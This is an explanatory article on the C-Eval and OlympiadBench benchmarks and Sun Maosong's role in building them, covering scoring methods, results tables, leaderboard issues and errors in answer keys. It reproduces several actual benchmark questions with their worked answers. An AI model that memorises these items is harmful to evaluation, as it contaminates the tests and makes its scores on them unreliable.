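# C-Eval and OlympiadBench: two AI benchmarks co-authored by Sun Maosong

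## Why the benchmarks were built and what Sun Maosong did

C-Eval and OlympiadBench are sets of exam questions that researchers use to measure the abilities of AI models. C-Eval came out in May 2023 and consists of 13,948 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. OlympiadBench followed in February 2024, with 8,476 harder problems in mathematics and physics, most in Chinese and the rest in English. Different teams made them for different reasons, and Sun Maosong is one of only two people who belonged to both teams.

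Sun is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing and signs English-language papers as Maosong Sun. GESDA's profile *Maosong Sun* (2025) lists computational linguistics and Chinese language computing among Sun's research interests. Jin (2023) also identifies Sun as executive vice director of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence in *Basic Scientific Breakthroughs Are Key to LLM Development, AI Expert Says*.

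### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The models here are mostly large language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on huge amounts of it, and so can answer a question typed in as a prompt. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. On a test with four options per question, random guessing gets about 25% right, so an accuracy of 30% is only slightly better than chance.

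Accuracy also depends on how the tester asks the question. In one C-Eval chemistry question, mixing a strong acid of pH 2 with a strong alkali of pH 13 gives a mixture of pH 11, and the model must choose the volume ratio of acid to alkali from 11:1, 9:1, 1:11 and 1:9. In the answer-only setting, the tester asks only for the letter of the right option. In the chain-of-thought setting, the tester asks the model to write out its reasoning first. A good answer would then say that the alkali contains 0.1 moles of hydroxide per litre, the acid contains 0.01 moles of hydrogen ions per litre, and the mixture must contain 0.001 moles of hydroxide per litre. With x litres of acid and y litres of alkali, (0.1y − 0.01x)/(x + y) = 0.001, which gives a ratio of 9:1.

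The tester can also include solved examples in the prompt. A five-shot prompt contains five, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. These examples shouldn't come from the questions that count towards the score, so C-Eval divides its questions into three splits. The development split supplies the solved examples. Developers use the validation split for tuning, for instance to choose between settings, and the reported score comes from the test split.

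Two problems can make a benchmark useless even if all its questions are good. One is data contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains benchmark questions or answers. The model may then remember an answer that it could not have worked out. The other is saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Concern about contamination influenced how both teams collected their questions, and saturation was a major reason for building OlympiadBench.

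### Chinese models without a suitable Chinese test

By the spring of 2023, Chinese institutions had released several large language models. In *C-EVAL*, Huang, Bai and colleagues mention GLM-130B from Tsinghua, Wenxin Yiyan from the search company Baidu, and MOSS from Fudan University. They complain that methods for testing such models in Chinese lagged far behind the models.

The better tests were mainly in English. A prominent one was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a collection of multiple-choice questions from real exams and books in many fields. Language models scored close to chance on MMLU until they reached the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. That is roughly how a test of advanced ability should work, since weak models fail it and stronger ones get different scores. Other groups had aimed for breadth. BIG-bench has 204 tasks, and HELM scores models on 42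 tasks by seven measures, including accuracy.

The standard Chinese test was *CLUE* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2020), which put together nine tasks on original Chinese text. In some, a model classifies a sentence or a pair of sentences, and in others it answers questions about a passage. By the time of C-Eval, models had already overtaken people on GLUE, the English counterpart of CLUE, which also tests language understanding. Tasks like these made sense for the models of 2020, but they are a poor measure of whether a model knows any contract law or can solve a mechanics problem, which is the sort of thing people were asking of models by 2023.

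Huang and colleagues call CLUE the best available Chinese benchmark and do not cite *CUGE* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2021), a later one that Sun had co-authored. Yao and colleagues objected that benchmark makers tended to combine commonly used datasets without first asking which abilities the whole should cover. They also objected to averaging quite different measures into a single number, which hides where a model is weak. For their own benchmark, they first named seven language capabilities, drawing in part on the syllabus of the Gaokao, China's national college entrance exam. They then chose tasks for each capability and datasets for each task, with 21 datasets in all after an update in April 2022. CUGE reports a score at every level and adjusts each dataset's score against a standard baseline model so that no single measure dominates.

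So CUGE was broader than CLUE, and "best available" is open to dispute. But CUGE still did not serve Huang and colleagues' purpose. Its only test of mathematical reasoning is one set of school word problems. Nearly all of its datasets also come with training examples, including 21,000 for the word problems and millions for machine translation. This suits a time when researchers trained a model separately for each task, whereas users in 2023 put their questions directly to a general-purpose model.

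Two benchmarks more similar to C-Eval, AGIEval and MMCU, appeared in April 2023, weeks before it. AGIEval includes questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese lawyers' qualification test and the civil service exam. MMCU covers medicine, law, psychology and education. C-Eval was therefore not the first benchmark to test language models with Chinese exam questions. Huang and colleagues distinguish it by its wider range of subjects, 52 in all, and its four levels of difficulty, from middle school to professional qualifications. They also grouped the eight subjects in mathematics, physics and chemistry that need the most reasoning as C-Eval Hard, which they describe as the first Chinese benchmark with reasoning questions of that complexity.

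Their other objection to AGIEval and MMCU is the risk of contamination. Both benchmarks reuse exact questions from past national exams, which circulate widely online, so a developer who gathers training text from the web may well collect them by accident. Huang and colleagues therefore relied mainly on mock exams.

### Why not translate an English test?

Translating an English benchmark would have been much less work, and OpenAI had already tested GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, on translated versions of one. Huang and colleagues argue that even a flawless translation would be inadequate, because people in China will ask a model about Chinese law, history and culture, and a model for those users should be tested on those subjects. English benchmarks are biased towards the domestic knowledge of the countries that produce them, and translation doesn't change that. For example, a question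 about American income tax still tests knowledge of American tax law after it is translated into Chinese.

The argument is convincing for much of C-Eval, including subjects such as law, modern Chinese history, tax accountancy and the tour guide's qualification. It is much weaker for the 20 of 52 subjects in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which contain about a third of the questions. A translated problem in discrete mathematics would test much the same ability as one written in Chinese. For those subjects, the better reason to build a new benchmark was that Chinese had no exam-based test of comparable difficulty and range.

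Huang and colleagues also wanted to help developers improve their models. Two models may hold a casual conversation about equally well and still differ a great deal on hard tasks, so a developer who judges by conversation will miss important weaknesses. Scores by subject show where to improve. In the project's public repository, C-Eval, the team writes that it hopes developers will use the questions to track progress and find their models' strengths and shortcomings. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the paper later in 2023.

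### A harder test for stronger models

*OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) appeared nine months after C-Eval and addressed a different problem. Two English mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, had become too easy. GSM8K consists of elementary word problems that take at most eight steps of basic arithmetic, and MATH consists of competition problems. With special prompting techniques, GPT-4 had reached 97.0% on GSM8K and 84.3% on MATH.

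A score of 97.0% leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. The MATH score leaves more room, and He and colleagues claim only that saturation may come soon. Their argument is convincing because, despite these scores, models at the time could not do expert-level mathematical reasoning on their own and were not yet much use to mathematicians with complex problems. Researchers need a harder test when models get nearly full marks but still lack the skill the test is meant to measure.

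Physics also lacked a demanding benchmark, and had never had one. Several of the existing collections contained school-level multiple-choice questions. The OlympiadBench paper lists C-Eval, which Sun and one other member of the OlympiadBench team had helped make, among the benchmarks that test physics only by multiple choice. The team preferred open-ended problems, where a model must produce the answer itself and can't guess from a list of options or rule out the implausible ones.

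Sun and his colleagues' third complaint was that most of these benchmarks were text only, although a geometry problem often makes no sense without its figure and a physics problem may depend on a drawing of the apparatus. Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, were by then common enough to test. Their own comparison includes two college-level benchmarks, SciBench and MMMU, that already combined mathematics, physics and images. But these had only 295 and 443 physics questions, compared with 2,334 in OlympiadBench, and their questions were below competition level.

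He and colleagues present OlympiadBench as a measure of progress towards expert-level reasoning anywhere. Three quarters of the problems are in Chinese, but He and colleagues do not appeal to the needs of Chinese users or argue that China needs a physics test of its own. They name as their inspiration AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that had come close to the level of International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists in geometry proofs. They published the paper in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main conference on language processing.

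### Sun's part in the two projects

C-Eval's statement of contributions lists Sun in one category, advising. Sun was one of three advisers on the team of thirteen, along with Yao Fu of the University of Edinburgh and Junxian He, then at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Junxian He was the main adviser, and he initiated and organised the project. Nine other authors collected and checked the questions. Yuzhen Huang, Yuzhuo Bai and Junxian He wrote most of the paper, and the remaining authors, including Sun, helped to proofread it.

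Ten of OlympiadBench's fourteen authors worked or studied at Tsinghua. Sun is listed last. In computer science, that position often goes to a senior researcher who supervised the work, but author order doesn't show how much Sun shaped the design. The corresponding authors, who handle questions about the paper from readers and editors, are Xu Han and Zhiyuan Liu.

Yuzhuo Bai of Tsinghua is the other person on both papers, and Bai's practical work on C-Eval is much better documented than Sun's. Bai shared first authorship of C-Eval with Huang, collected questions, tested one of the models and revised the worked explanations. Bai is also the third author of OlympiadBench. Sun had greater formal responsibility for CUGE, as its last-listed author and, like Liu, one of its five corresponding authors.

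The arguments for the two benchmarks are those of the teams that signed the papers, and not necessarily Sun's personal views. In the interview with Jin, two months after C-Eval's release, Sun said that half a year of catching up had narrowed the gap between Chinese and foreign models without any qualitative change. He proposed basic science as the remedy. The published interview contains nothing about how to measure the gap.

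Sun spoke about benchmarks at the MEET2026 conference, around the end of 2025. Sharma's *Tsinghua's Sun Maosong* gives an edited English version of the talk with Sharma's own comments mixed in, so it is a guide to Sun's arguments but a poor source for exact quotations. In it, Sun says that models working with text and images have beaten nearly all benchmarks. Sun's example is the deliberately difficult benchmark that Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced in *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. Sun says top human experts might score five points on it, while the models of the day scored thirty or forty.

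Sun expected that within a few years no exam with standard answers would be too hard for a machine. That prediction covers C-Eval and most of OlympiadBench, which rely on such answers. Sun thought it would be harder to get machines to act competently in the physical world, and doubted that humanoid robots would handle complex, open-ended tasks on their own within five years.

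## C-Eval: Chinese exam questions for language models

Each C-Eval question has four options, exactly one of which is correct. Of the 52 subjects, seven are from middle school, eight from high school, 25 from college and 12 from professional qualifications, such as those for physicians, accountants and fire engineers. College and professional subjects account for more than three quarters of the questions.

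Huang and colleagues included almost all the standard school subjects. They left out English, and middle school Chinese because its exams mostly require written answers. For the college level, they chose at least one subject from each of the 13 degree categories that the Ministry of Education recognises. Some questions need only recall. For example, a student can answer a college economics question about the Lorenz curve, a graph of income distribution, by remembering that a deeper curve means more inequality. Others need several steps of calculation, like the acid and alkali problem.

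Five subjects belong to China's official political curriculum: middle school politics, high school politics, Marxism, Mao Zedong Thought, and a college course in ideological and moral cultivation. Together they make up almost a tenth of the overall score. The right answer in these subjects is the one the course teaches, so a high score shows that a model knows the syllabus, not that the doctrine is true.

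### From prompt to score

The acid and alkali problem is one of the 260 questions in the development split, which has five for each subject and doesn't count towards a score. Testers give models the scored questions in the same format. The prompt starts with a line of Chinese that introduces multiple-choice questions from an exam in the subject and asks for the right answer. Then come the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer" with a colon. The model continues the text, and a short program finds the letter in its response and compares it with the key. For the acid and alkali problem, the correct letter is B, for 9:1. A model that does the chemistry correctly but inverts the ratio would choose D, 1:9, and be marked wrong.

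For chain-of-thought testing, the prompt ends with the Chinese for "let's think step by step", and the program looks for the answer letter after the reasoning. The solved examples for these tests need worked explanations, which GPT-4 drafted and team members revised by hand.

Some models don't write a clear letter. For these, the method recommended in the C-Eval repository is to take whichever of A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as the next piece of text. That method doesn't work for chain-of-thought, where the reasoning has to come first. Two careful testers can therefore get different scores from the same model.

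Because only the answer's letter counts, a model can get full marks with bad reasoning. Huang and colleagues include an example, apparently without meaning to. A computer architecture question states that memory address 2500H contains the value 3500H and asks for the operand at effective address 2500H. (The H marks a number in base 16.) The answer is the value at that address, 3500H. The model instead subtracted one address from another to get 1000H, added this to 2500H, and got 3500H by luck.

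The validation split has 1,346 questions with public answers. The test split has 12,342, and the team keeps those answers private. To get a test score, developers upload a file of the model's answer letters to the C-Eval website, which returns the accuracy within seconds and allows five submissions a day. For quick checks, the validation split is a good substitute, since GPT-4 scored 66.7% on it and 66.4% on the test split. But it averages fewer than 30 questions per subject, too few to judge a model well in any one subject.

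The overall score is the average of the accuracies for the 52 subjects, so every subject counts equally no matter how many questions it has. College economics has 557 questions and middle school geography has 125, so one geography question affects the overall score more than four times as much as one economics question.

Always choosing C, the most common right answer, would score about 26%, hardly better than random guessing. Huang and colleagues also checked whether the order of the options matters by testing three models on five different orders for each question. ChatGPT averaged 50.5% with a variance of 0.6, so its score typically moved by less than one percentage point.

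### The first results

The team tested 11 models for the first release. The table gives the scores of seven, in per cent. The zero-shot and five-shot columns are for answer-only prompts.

| Model | Developer | Zero-shot | Five-shot | Five-shot with chain-of-thought | C-Eval Hard, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 66.4 | 68.7 | 68.3 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 51.0 | 54.4 | 50.0 | 36.7 |
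| Claude-v1.3 | Anthropic | 50.5 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 37.6 |
| Bloomz-mt | BigScience | 44.3 | 39.0 | – | 30.8 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua | 44.0 | 40.3 | 28.8 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA-65B | Meta | 34.7 | 38.8 | 30.3 | 29.8 |
| MOSS | Fudan | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 28.4 |

GPT-4 was the only model to score above 60%. GLM-130B did best among the Chinese-oriented models, but was 7.0 points behind ChatGPT in the zero-shot test. The gap was 12.3 points in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), 2.2 in social science and 1.1 in the humanities. GLM-130B outscored ChatGPT on Mao Zedong Thought (67.6% to 56.6%), modern Chinese history (59.9% to 46.2%) and the tour guide's qualification (63.2% to 53.4%).

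Huang and colleagues infer that a model trained on more Chinese text might match or beat ChatGPT in areas such as Chinese history, politics and law. Their subject scores only partly support this. ChatGPT beat GLM-130B in both law subjects and in school politics at both levels, and the two tied in school history. GPT-4 beat GLM-130B in all 52 subjects, including Mao Zedong Thought. Chinese training text probably helped GLM-130B in a few subjects, but it didn't make up for a large difference in general ability.

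How far Chinese models lagged behind ChatGPT overall in May 2023 also depended on the prompt. Five solved examples raised ChatGPT's score and lowered GLM-130B's, so the gap doubled from 7.0 points to 14.1. Four other models also did worse with examples. All five models that did worse had gone through instruction tuning, extra training in following instructions. Huang and colleagues suspect that this training included too few prompts with solved examples, though they didn't test this.

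Chain-of-thought prompting helped less than one might expect, because many C-Eval questions need knowledge more than reasoning and some of the models were bad at writing out their reasoning. GPT-4's average score hardly changed, but its score rose by almost ten points in college physics and more than eight in probability and statistics.

The team also reports that ChatGLM-6B, a small chat model from Tsinghua, doubled its score in middle school physics from 20.2% to 41.0%. The team's other figures give good reason to doubt this result. In their list of answer-only scores by subject, ChatGLM-6B gets 3.4% in middle school mathematics, far below what guessing would give, so the model must often have produced no usable letter. Its STEM scores in the same list average about 23%, but its STEM average in the main results is 30.4%.

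The first results leave out three of the best-known Chinese models: Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen and iFlytek's Xunfei Xinghuo. Their developers had not opened them to the public, and Huang and colleagues, who acknowledge that these models may have been strong, had no authorisation to test them and publish the scores. GLM-130B's 44.0% was the best score among the Chinese models they could test, so it may understate what Chinese companies had achieved by then.

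### C-Eval Hard

The eight subjects of C-Eval Hard contain about 1,600 questions. In one from advanced mathematics, the task is to integrate (x² + 1) dy dz − 2y dz dx + 3z dx dy over the outer side of the surface of the region bounded by the plane 2x + y + 2z = 2 and the three coordinate planes. The options are 1/2, 1, 3/2 and 5/2. The divergence theorem turns the surface integral into an integral of 2x + 1 over the region's volume. The region is a pyramid with volume 1/3, and the 2x term adds 1/6, so the answer is 1/2.

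On questions like this, most of the models did little better than guessing. Only GPT-4, ChatGPT and the two Claude models beat guessing by ten points or more in any setting. GPT-4 was far ahead of the rest, and on these questions it benefited from writing out its reasoning, scoring 56.8% with chain-of-thought compared with 54.9% with five solved examples. The same change lowered GLM-130B's score from 30.3% to 22.6%, slightly below guessing. C-Eval Hard was therefore of little use for ranking the weaker models, whose scores were all close to 25%.

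### The public leaderboard

The C-Eval website also had a public leaderboard, which Chinese developers filled quickly. *Leaderboard*, a copy on the Chinese blogging site CSDN with entries up to 19 July 2023, puts ChatGLM2 first with 71.1% and GPT-4 second with 68.7%. ChatGLM2 was a new model from Tsinghua and the company Zhipu AI. The copy looks reliable, since its averages for all 11 models that the C-Eval team had tested match those in the paper.

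Two months after the first results, a Chinese model, ChatGLM2, had overtaken GPT-4 on the leaderboard. Its lead came mainly from the humanities, where it was 9.2 points ahead. GPT-4 was still ahead in STEM and on C-Eval Hard, where it scored 54.9% against ChatGLM2's 50%. One other Chinese model, AiLMe-100B from the company APUS, scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on C-Eval Hard, with 55.3%, but GPT-4 had reached 56.8% with chain-of-thought prompting, which the leaderboard did not use.

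The scores also came from different testers. The C-Eval team had tested GPT-4 in May, while users had submitted 21 of the 32 entries, including ChatGLM2's. Users could choose their own prompts, and their results became public only if they asked. A developer could therefore test several versions of a model and publish only the best score, which nobody was doing for GPT-4.

The small version of ChatGLM2 shows roughly how much this can matter. Its developers' model card, *ChatGLM2-6B*, reports a 33% improvement on C-Eval over the previous version, which is consistent with the 51.7% on the leaderboard. But when Huang and colleagues ran ChatGLM2-6B for their test of option order, it averaged 45.9%. The difference of almost six points, more than twice ChatGLM2's lead over GPT-4, may come from the prompt or the exact version of the model.

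Dong (2023), in *The GLM LLMs*, a slide deck on the ChatGLM models, notes that the models on the C-Eval leaderboard, except GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude, came out after the leaderboard did. The Chinese developers could therefore use C-Eval as a target while building their models.

On *SuperCLUE* (2023), another Chinese benchmark from that same month, GPT-4 beat MiniMax, the best of the Chinese models, by more than ten points on multiple-choice questions and had almost twice its win rate on open-ended ones. This doesn't refute the C-Eval ranking, because SuperCLUE tested the small version of ChatGLM2. But the results suggest that multiple-choice scores can hide differences between models. Seven of the eight Chinese models scored between 55% and 60% on SuperCLUE's multiple-choice questions, while their results on the open-ended questions ranged from 12.5% to 41.5%.

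### Scores above 90%

C-Eval scores kept rising. LLM Reference's C-Eval page (2026), which quotes scores from developers' own reports and model cards, lists Alibaba's Qwen-72B at 83.3%, DeepSeek-V3 at 90.1%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, at 92.8%. The top three models on LLM Stats' C-Eval page (2026) are Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus (93.3%) and Qwen3.5-397B (93.0%), followed by Moonshot's Kimi K2 Base (92.5%).

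These last differences are too small to rank the models. If a model's true accuracy is p, the random choice of n questions shifts its score by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 93%, this is 0.2 percentage points on the test split and 0.7 on the validation split. Developers use both splits and don't always state which. On the validation split, two equally good models could easily differ by 0.8 points, the gap between first and third place. Such a gap is less likely on the test split, but changing only the prompt moved GPT-4's score by 2.3 points in 2023.

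C-Eval is saturated for the best models, but it can still identify a weak one. Alibaba's model card lists a score of 46.4% without written reasoning for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, while the other models in the same comparison scored from 61.0% to 80.2%. Developers also report C-Eval scores for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Tencent reported 92.0% for Hy4 flash Base. A low score would suggest that a base model's training text had left gaps in its knowledge of Chinese school and professional subjects.

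Every developer named on the two tracking pages is Chinese, so the pages can't show whether a Chinese model has taken the lead that GPT-4 held in May 2023. Western companies may have published C-Eval scores elsewhere. The benchmark remains in use, and its dataset page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists about 36,900 downloads.

### Errors in the answer key

Once models score above 90%, wrong answer keys start to matter. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model capable of answering every question correctly can lose up to five points, and part of the difference between two strong models' scores will come from how often their answers match the wrong keys.

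MMLU, C-Eval's English counterpart, has many such errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of its questions are faulty because the answer key is wrong, the question is unclear or more than one option is right. In virology, 57% of the questions examined were faulty. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a similar check of 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. The researchers gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. In four of the benchmarks, including GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was higher than leading models' reported error rates.

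Neither audit covers C-Eval. Huang and colleagues describe several rounds of manual checking but don't estimate how many errors remain. If C-Eval were as faulty as MMLU, and no model ever matched a wrong answer key, the highest possible score would be about 93.5%, just above Qwen3.6 Plus's 93.3%. The real maximum is probably higher, so the best models may not have reached it. A model can match a wrong key by chance or from memory, and an unclear question may still have an answer that a good model can find. Tencent's model card also gives a score of 95.0% for another model.

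Auditing the validation split would take little work. A model with 93% accuracy gets only about 95 of the split's 1,346 questions wrong, and a few subject experts could check those by hand. Only the C-Eval team can do the same for the test split, because the team holds the answers.

Huang and colleagues write that C-Eval is far from a perfect evaluation of language models. It doesn't test whether a model can operate other software, and it doesn't measure safety, bias or robustness. They leave all of these to future work.

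## OlympiadBench: competition problems in mathematics and physics

The published version of OlympiadBench has 6,142 mathematics problems and 2,334 physics problems. Of these, 6,351 are in Chinese and 2,125 in English, and 57% come with images. Only 34% are competition problems, despite the benchmark's name. The other 66% are at the level of the Gaokao. Wisdom Way AI Lab, a project partner, supplied questions for this part.

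He and colleagues deliberately included the easier problems because they expected that only large models could solve olympiad problems. Small models would therefore score near zero on a set of only olympiad problems, which could not be used to rank them. The difficulty rises gradually from gaokao questions through Chinese competitions to international olympiads.

In the dataset that He and colleagues published, every English problem comes from a competition, but only 744 of the Chinese problems do. Those 744 are all in mathematics, and the Chinese physics problems are all at Gaokao level. The difference between a model's English and Chinese scores therefore partly reflects the level and subject of the problems, apart from any effect of language.

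The competition problems also vary a lot in difficulty. The largest sources include the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the American Regions Mathematics League and Canada's Euclid contest. In one English-language problem, the solver must express y as a function of x, given that log₂x − 2 log₂y = 2. A good school student can do this in two lines, by combining the logarithms to get x/y² = 4 and then solving for y = ½√x.

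Another, much harder problem involves a snail on a circle of circumference 1. The snail receives a sequence of distances, all shorter than C, and studies it before choosing a direction for each crawl. The task is to find the largest C for which the snail can always avoid some point on the circle. The answer is 1/2. With C = 1/2, the snail can pick any point and always crawl towards it along the longer arc, which is at least 1/2 long. Proving that no larger C works takes far more effort.

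Many of the physics problems come in series. One series from the 2021 International Physics Olympiad starts with the electric potential around a charged ring and later asks for the focal length of a lens made from the ring, in terms of a constant from an earlier part. The dataset stores the earlier questions and their answers with each later question, so a model can attempt the last part without solving the earlier ones.

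Some sources still give OlympiadBench's size as 8,952 problems, the total in the first version from February 2024 and in a preprint of the paper. The team updated the data in March and July 2024, and the conference paper gives a total of 8,476. The number of open-ended problems fell from 7,254 to 6,728, while the number of proof problems rose from 1,698 to 1,748. The preprint also gives GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that takes images, an overall score of 17.23% in the abstract but 17.97% in the results table. The published version gives 17.97%.

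### How the scorer works

The prompt tells the model what type of answer to give and asks for it in a marked box at the end of the response. A program then compares the model's answer with the reference answer:

1. If the two match exactly after some tidying of the notation, the answer is right.
2. If they are intervals or tuples (ordered lists, such as coordinates), the program compares them element by element.
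3. If they are numbers, they must agree within a tolerance. The default is 0.00000001, so 0.3333 would not pass for 1/3. Physics problems can have a wider tolerance.
4. If both are equations, the program moves all the terms of each to one side and divides one side by the other.
5. If they are expressions, SymPy, a program for algebra, subtracts one from the other. The answer is right if the difference is zero.

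Suppose the reference answer is x + 2y = 3 and the model gives 2x + 4y = 6. Moving all the terms to one side gives x + 2y − 3 and 2x + 4y − 6. Dividing the second by the first gives 2, a constant, so the equations have the same solutions and the answer counts as correct. If the model had given 2x + 4y = 8, the quotient would still contain x and y, and the answer would be wrong.

As with C-Eval, only the final answer counts. In the snail problem, a model could find the easy argument for 1/2, guess that 1/2 is the maximum and get full marks. Chaoqun He and colleagues found correct answers with faulty reasoning, mainly where the answer was simple, such as 0.

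The scorer also rejects some correct answers. It doesn't treat a√b and √(a²b) as equal, even when the problem states that a is not negative, because it doesn't use the problem's conditions. Without that condition, the two can differ. For example, if a is −2 and b is 1, a√b is −2 and √(a²b) is 2.

Tolerances cause trouble in physics because the official solution often doesn't state one, so the team had to choose. In one problem, the official answer is √2 × 3970, or about 5,614.43. GPT-4V gave 5,615.88, which is 0.03% away, and the scorer marked it wrong. The paper lists the tolerance as 10, which would have let the answer pass, so that figure is probably a misprint.

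### The proof problems

These scoring methods don't work for the 1,748 proof problems, about a fifth of the benchmark. A proof has no final value to compare, and two correct proofs of the same theorem may share almost no lines. The main automatic method at the time required someone to translate the proof into a formal language that a computer can check, which takes expertise and a lot of work.

The reported scores therefore cover only the 6,728 open-ended problems. Gaokao-level problems make up 71% of those, an even larger share than in the full benchmark.

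The team checked a sample of the proofs by hand. GPT-4V got 6 of 81 Chinese competition proofs right. All six were fairly simple, either short calculations or classic results such as the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. It mostly couldn't finish the English proofs within the length limit.

### The first results

The team tested the models zero-shot. The overall score counts every problem equally, so mathematics has almost twice the weight of physics, whereas C-Eval averages over subjects. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that He and colleagues added to their leaderboard.

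| Model | Developer | Mathematics | Physics | Overall | Text-only problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 32.48 | 13.10 | 25.89 | 39.72 |
| GPT-4V | OpenAI | 21.70 | 10.74 | 17.97 | 29.07 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | Alibaba | 12.65 | 5.09 | 10.09 | 18.27 |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | Google | 5.14 | 2.45 | 4.22 | 7.34 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | LLaVA team | 4.30 | 2.08 | 3.65 | 5.87 |
| Yi-VL-34B | 01.AI | 4.23 | 1.46 | 3.42 | 5.72 |
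| GPT-4 | OpenAI | – | – | – | 29.93 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-RL | DeepSeek | – | – | – | 17.02 |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but in early 2024 they supported the team's argument that models were far from expert-level reasoning. Sun and his colleagues call Yi-VL-34B the best open model and write that GPT-4V's accuracy was more than five times higher. In their table, however, the best open model is LLaVA-NeXT-34B, and GPT-4V's accuracy is 4.9 times as high.

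Images were a large part of the difficulty. GPT-4V solved about 11% of the problems with images and 29% of those without, judging from the percentages and problem counts. Images also explain why, in mathematics, GPT-4V did worse on the Gaokao problems (21.27%) than on the supposedly harder English-language competition problems (27.18%). About 61% of the Gaokao problems had images, compared with only 18% of the English-language ones. On text-only problems, GPT-4V did better on the Gaokao (37.10%) than on the English-language competitions (28.93%), as expected.

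GPT-4V's lead over Qwen-VL-Max depended heavily on the type of problem. GPT-4V scored 27.18% on English competition mathematics, compared with 10.68% for Qwen-VL-Max. On Chinese competition mathematics, the scores were 14.87% and 13.21%, a difference of about eight problems out of 464, which could easily be chance.

Qwen-VL-Max, a Chinese model, did not always match GPT-4V on problems in Chinese. On the Gaokao mathematics problems, GPT-4V led it by 21.27% to 13.08%. Qwen-VL-Max was the only model to do better on the Chinese competition problems than on the English ones, and its Chinese training data may have helped. The Chinese competition problems were probably harder, since every other model did worse on them, including DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, another Chinese model, which fell from 19.44% to 2.70%.

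DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small model trained extensively on mathematical text, still did surprisingly well. It scored 17.02% on text-only problems, close to Qwen-VL-Max's 18.27% and more than twice the score of Google's model, but well below GPT-4V's 29.07%.

The team also examined 164 competition problems that GPT-4V had failed, 97 in mathematics and 67 in physics. In mathematics, the model typically made mistakes in long calculations or failed to consider every case. In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The solver must find the probability that the second roll is a 2.

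The first roll is odd with probability 1/3, which leaves two faces showing 2, and even with probability 2/3, which leaves one. The answer is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9, but GPT-4V treated 6 as odd and got 1/4. In physics it made almost no numerical errors, but it confused concepts and introduced irrelevant variables. For example, it mistook a force "vertical" to the ground for one perpendicular to a slope.

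### Faulty reference answers

Some answers in OlympiadBench are wrong or unusable, including the one for the logarithm problem. *ASyMOB* (2025) points out that the worked solution correctly ends in ½√x, but the separate answer field reads "½, √x", with a stray comma. A program that compares answers will therefore reject the correct one.

The physics problems seem to be worse. Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, randomly sampled 36 physics problems with symbolic answers and found 14 questionable because of ambiguous wording or mistakes in extracting the answer. One problem is to find the power that a charged particle radiates, using dimensional analysis. The reference answer is only the first line of the solution, a product of four quantities with unknown exponents, so models that worked out the exponents got no credit.

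Another problem asks for the speed of an upward air current that keeps a soap bubble from falling. It lists the quantities that the answer should contain, but the reference answer includes a term with the bubble's surface tension, which isn't listed. With the figures from earlier parts of the problem, this term changes the result by about 0.4%. Several models reasonably left it out, and the scorer marked their answers wrong.

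Fourteen out of 36 is 39%, but with so small a sample the true share could be from about 25% to 55%. The figure also applies only to physics problems with symbolic answers. Qiu and colleagues were presenting a rival benchmark, so they had a reason to look for faults. Even a fault rate of about 25% would be far above the 6.49% estimated for MMLU.

### Why later scores are hard to compare

Many later papers use only the 674 open-ended mathematics problems that are in English and have no images. These are convenient because a text-only model can attempt them and a program can score them. The *olympiad_bench* dataset, posted on Hugging Face by zkshan2002, has a test set of 675 problems, which is almost certainly the same selection counted slightly differently.

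A score on this subset isn't comparable to GPT-4V's 17.97%, because the subset contains only a tenth of the scored problems and excludes physics, Chinese-language problems and problems with images. On the subset, GPT-4V scored 28.93% and GPT-4 scored 30.42%, so a score of 60% there is about twice GPT-4's.

Papers don't always make clear which part of OlympiadBench they use. *MAS-OPD* (2026), on training several models to work together, lists OlympiadBench under mathematical reasoning but describes the whole collection, including its physics, Chinese problems, images and proofs. Qiu and colleagues report 58.7% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and give the benchmark's size as 8,000. DeepSeek-R1 takes only text, so this can't be a score on the full set. GPT-4's 29.93% on the text-only problems is a better comparison, and the difference suggests a large improvement within about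 a year.

Researchers still use OlympiadBench to compare training methods. It is one of seven mathematics tests in *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026), along with the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has only 30 problems per test set. For a model with 50% accuracy, the random choice of problems shifts the score by about nine percentage points on 30 problems and about two on 674. OlympiadBench is therefore better at detecting a modest improvement, unless the models already score near the maximum.

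### How the best models do on new olympiads

Developers now use other tests for their strongest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has sections on the 2026 IMO and two other mathematics benchmarks, but none on OlympiadBench. Results from recent olympiads are therefore a better guide to how close the best models are to saturating OlympiadBench.

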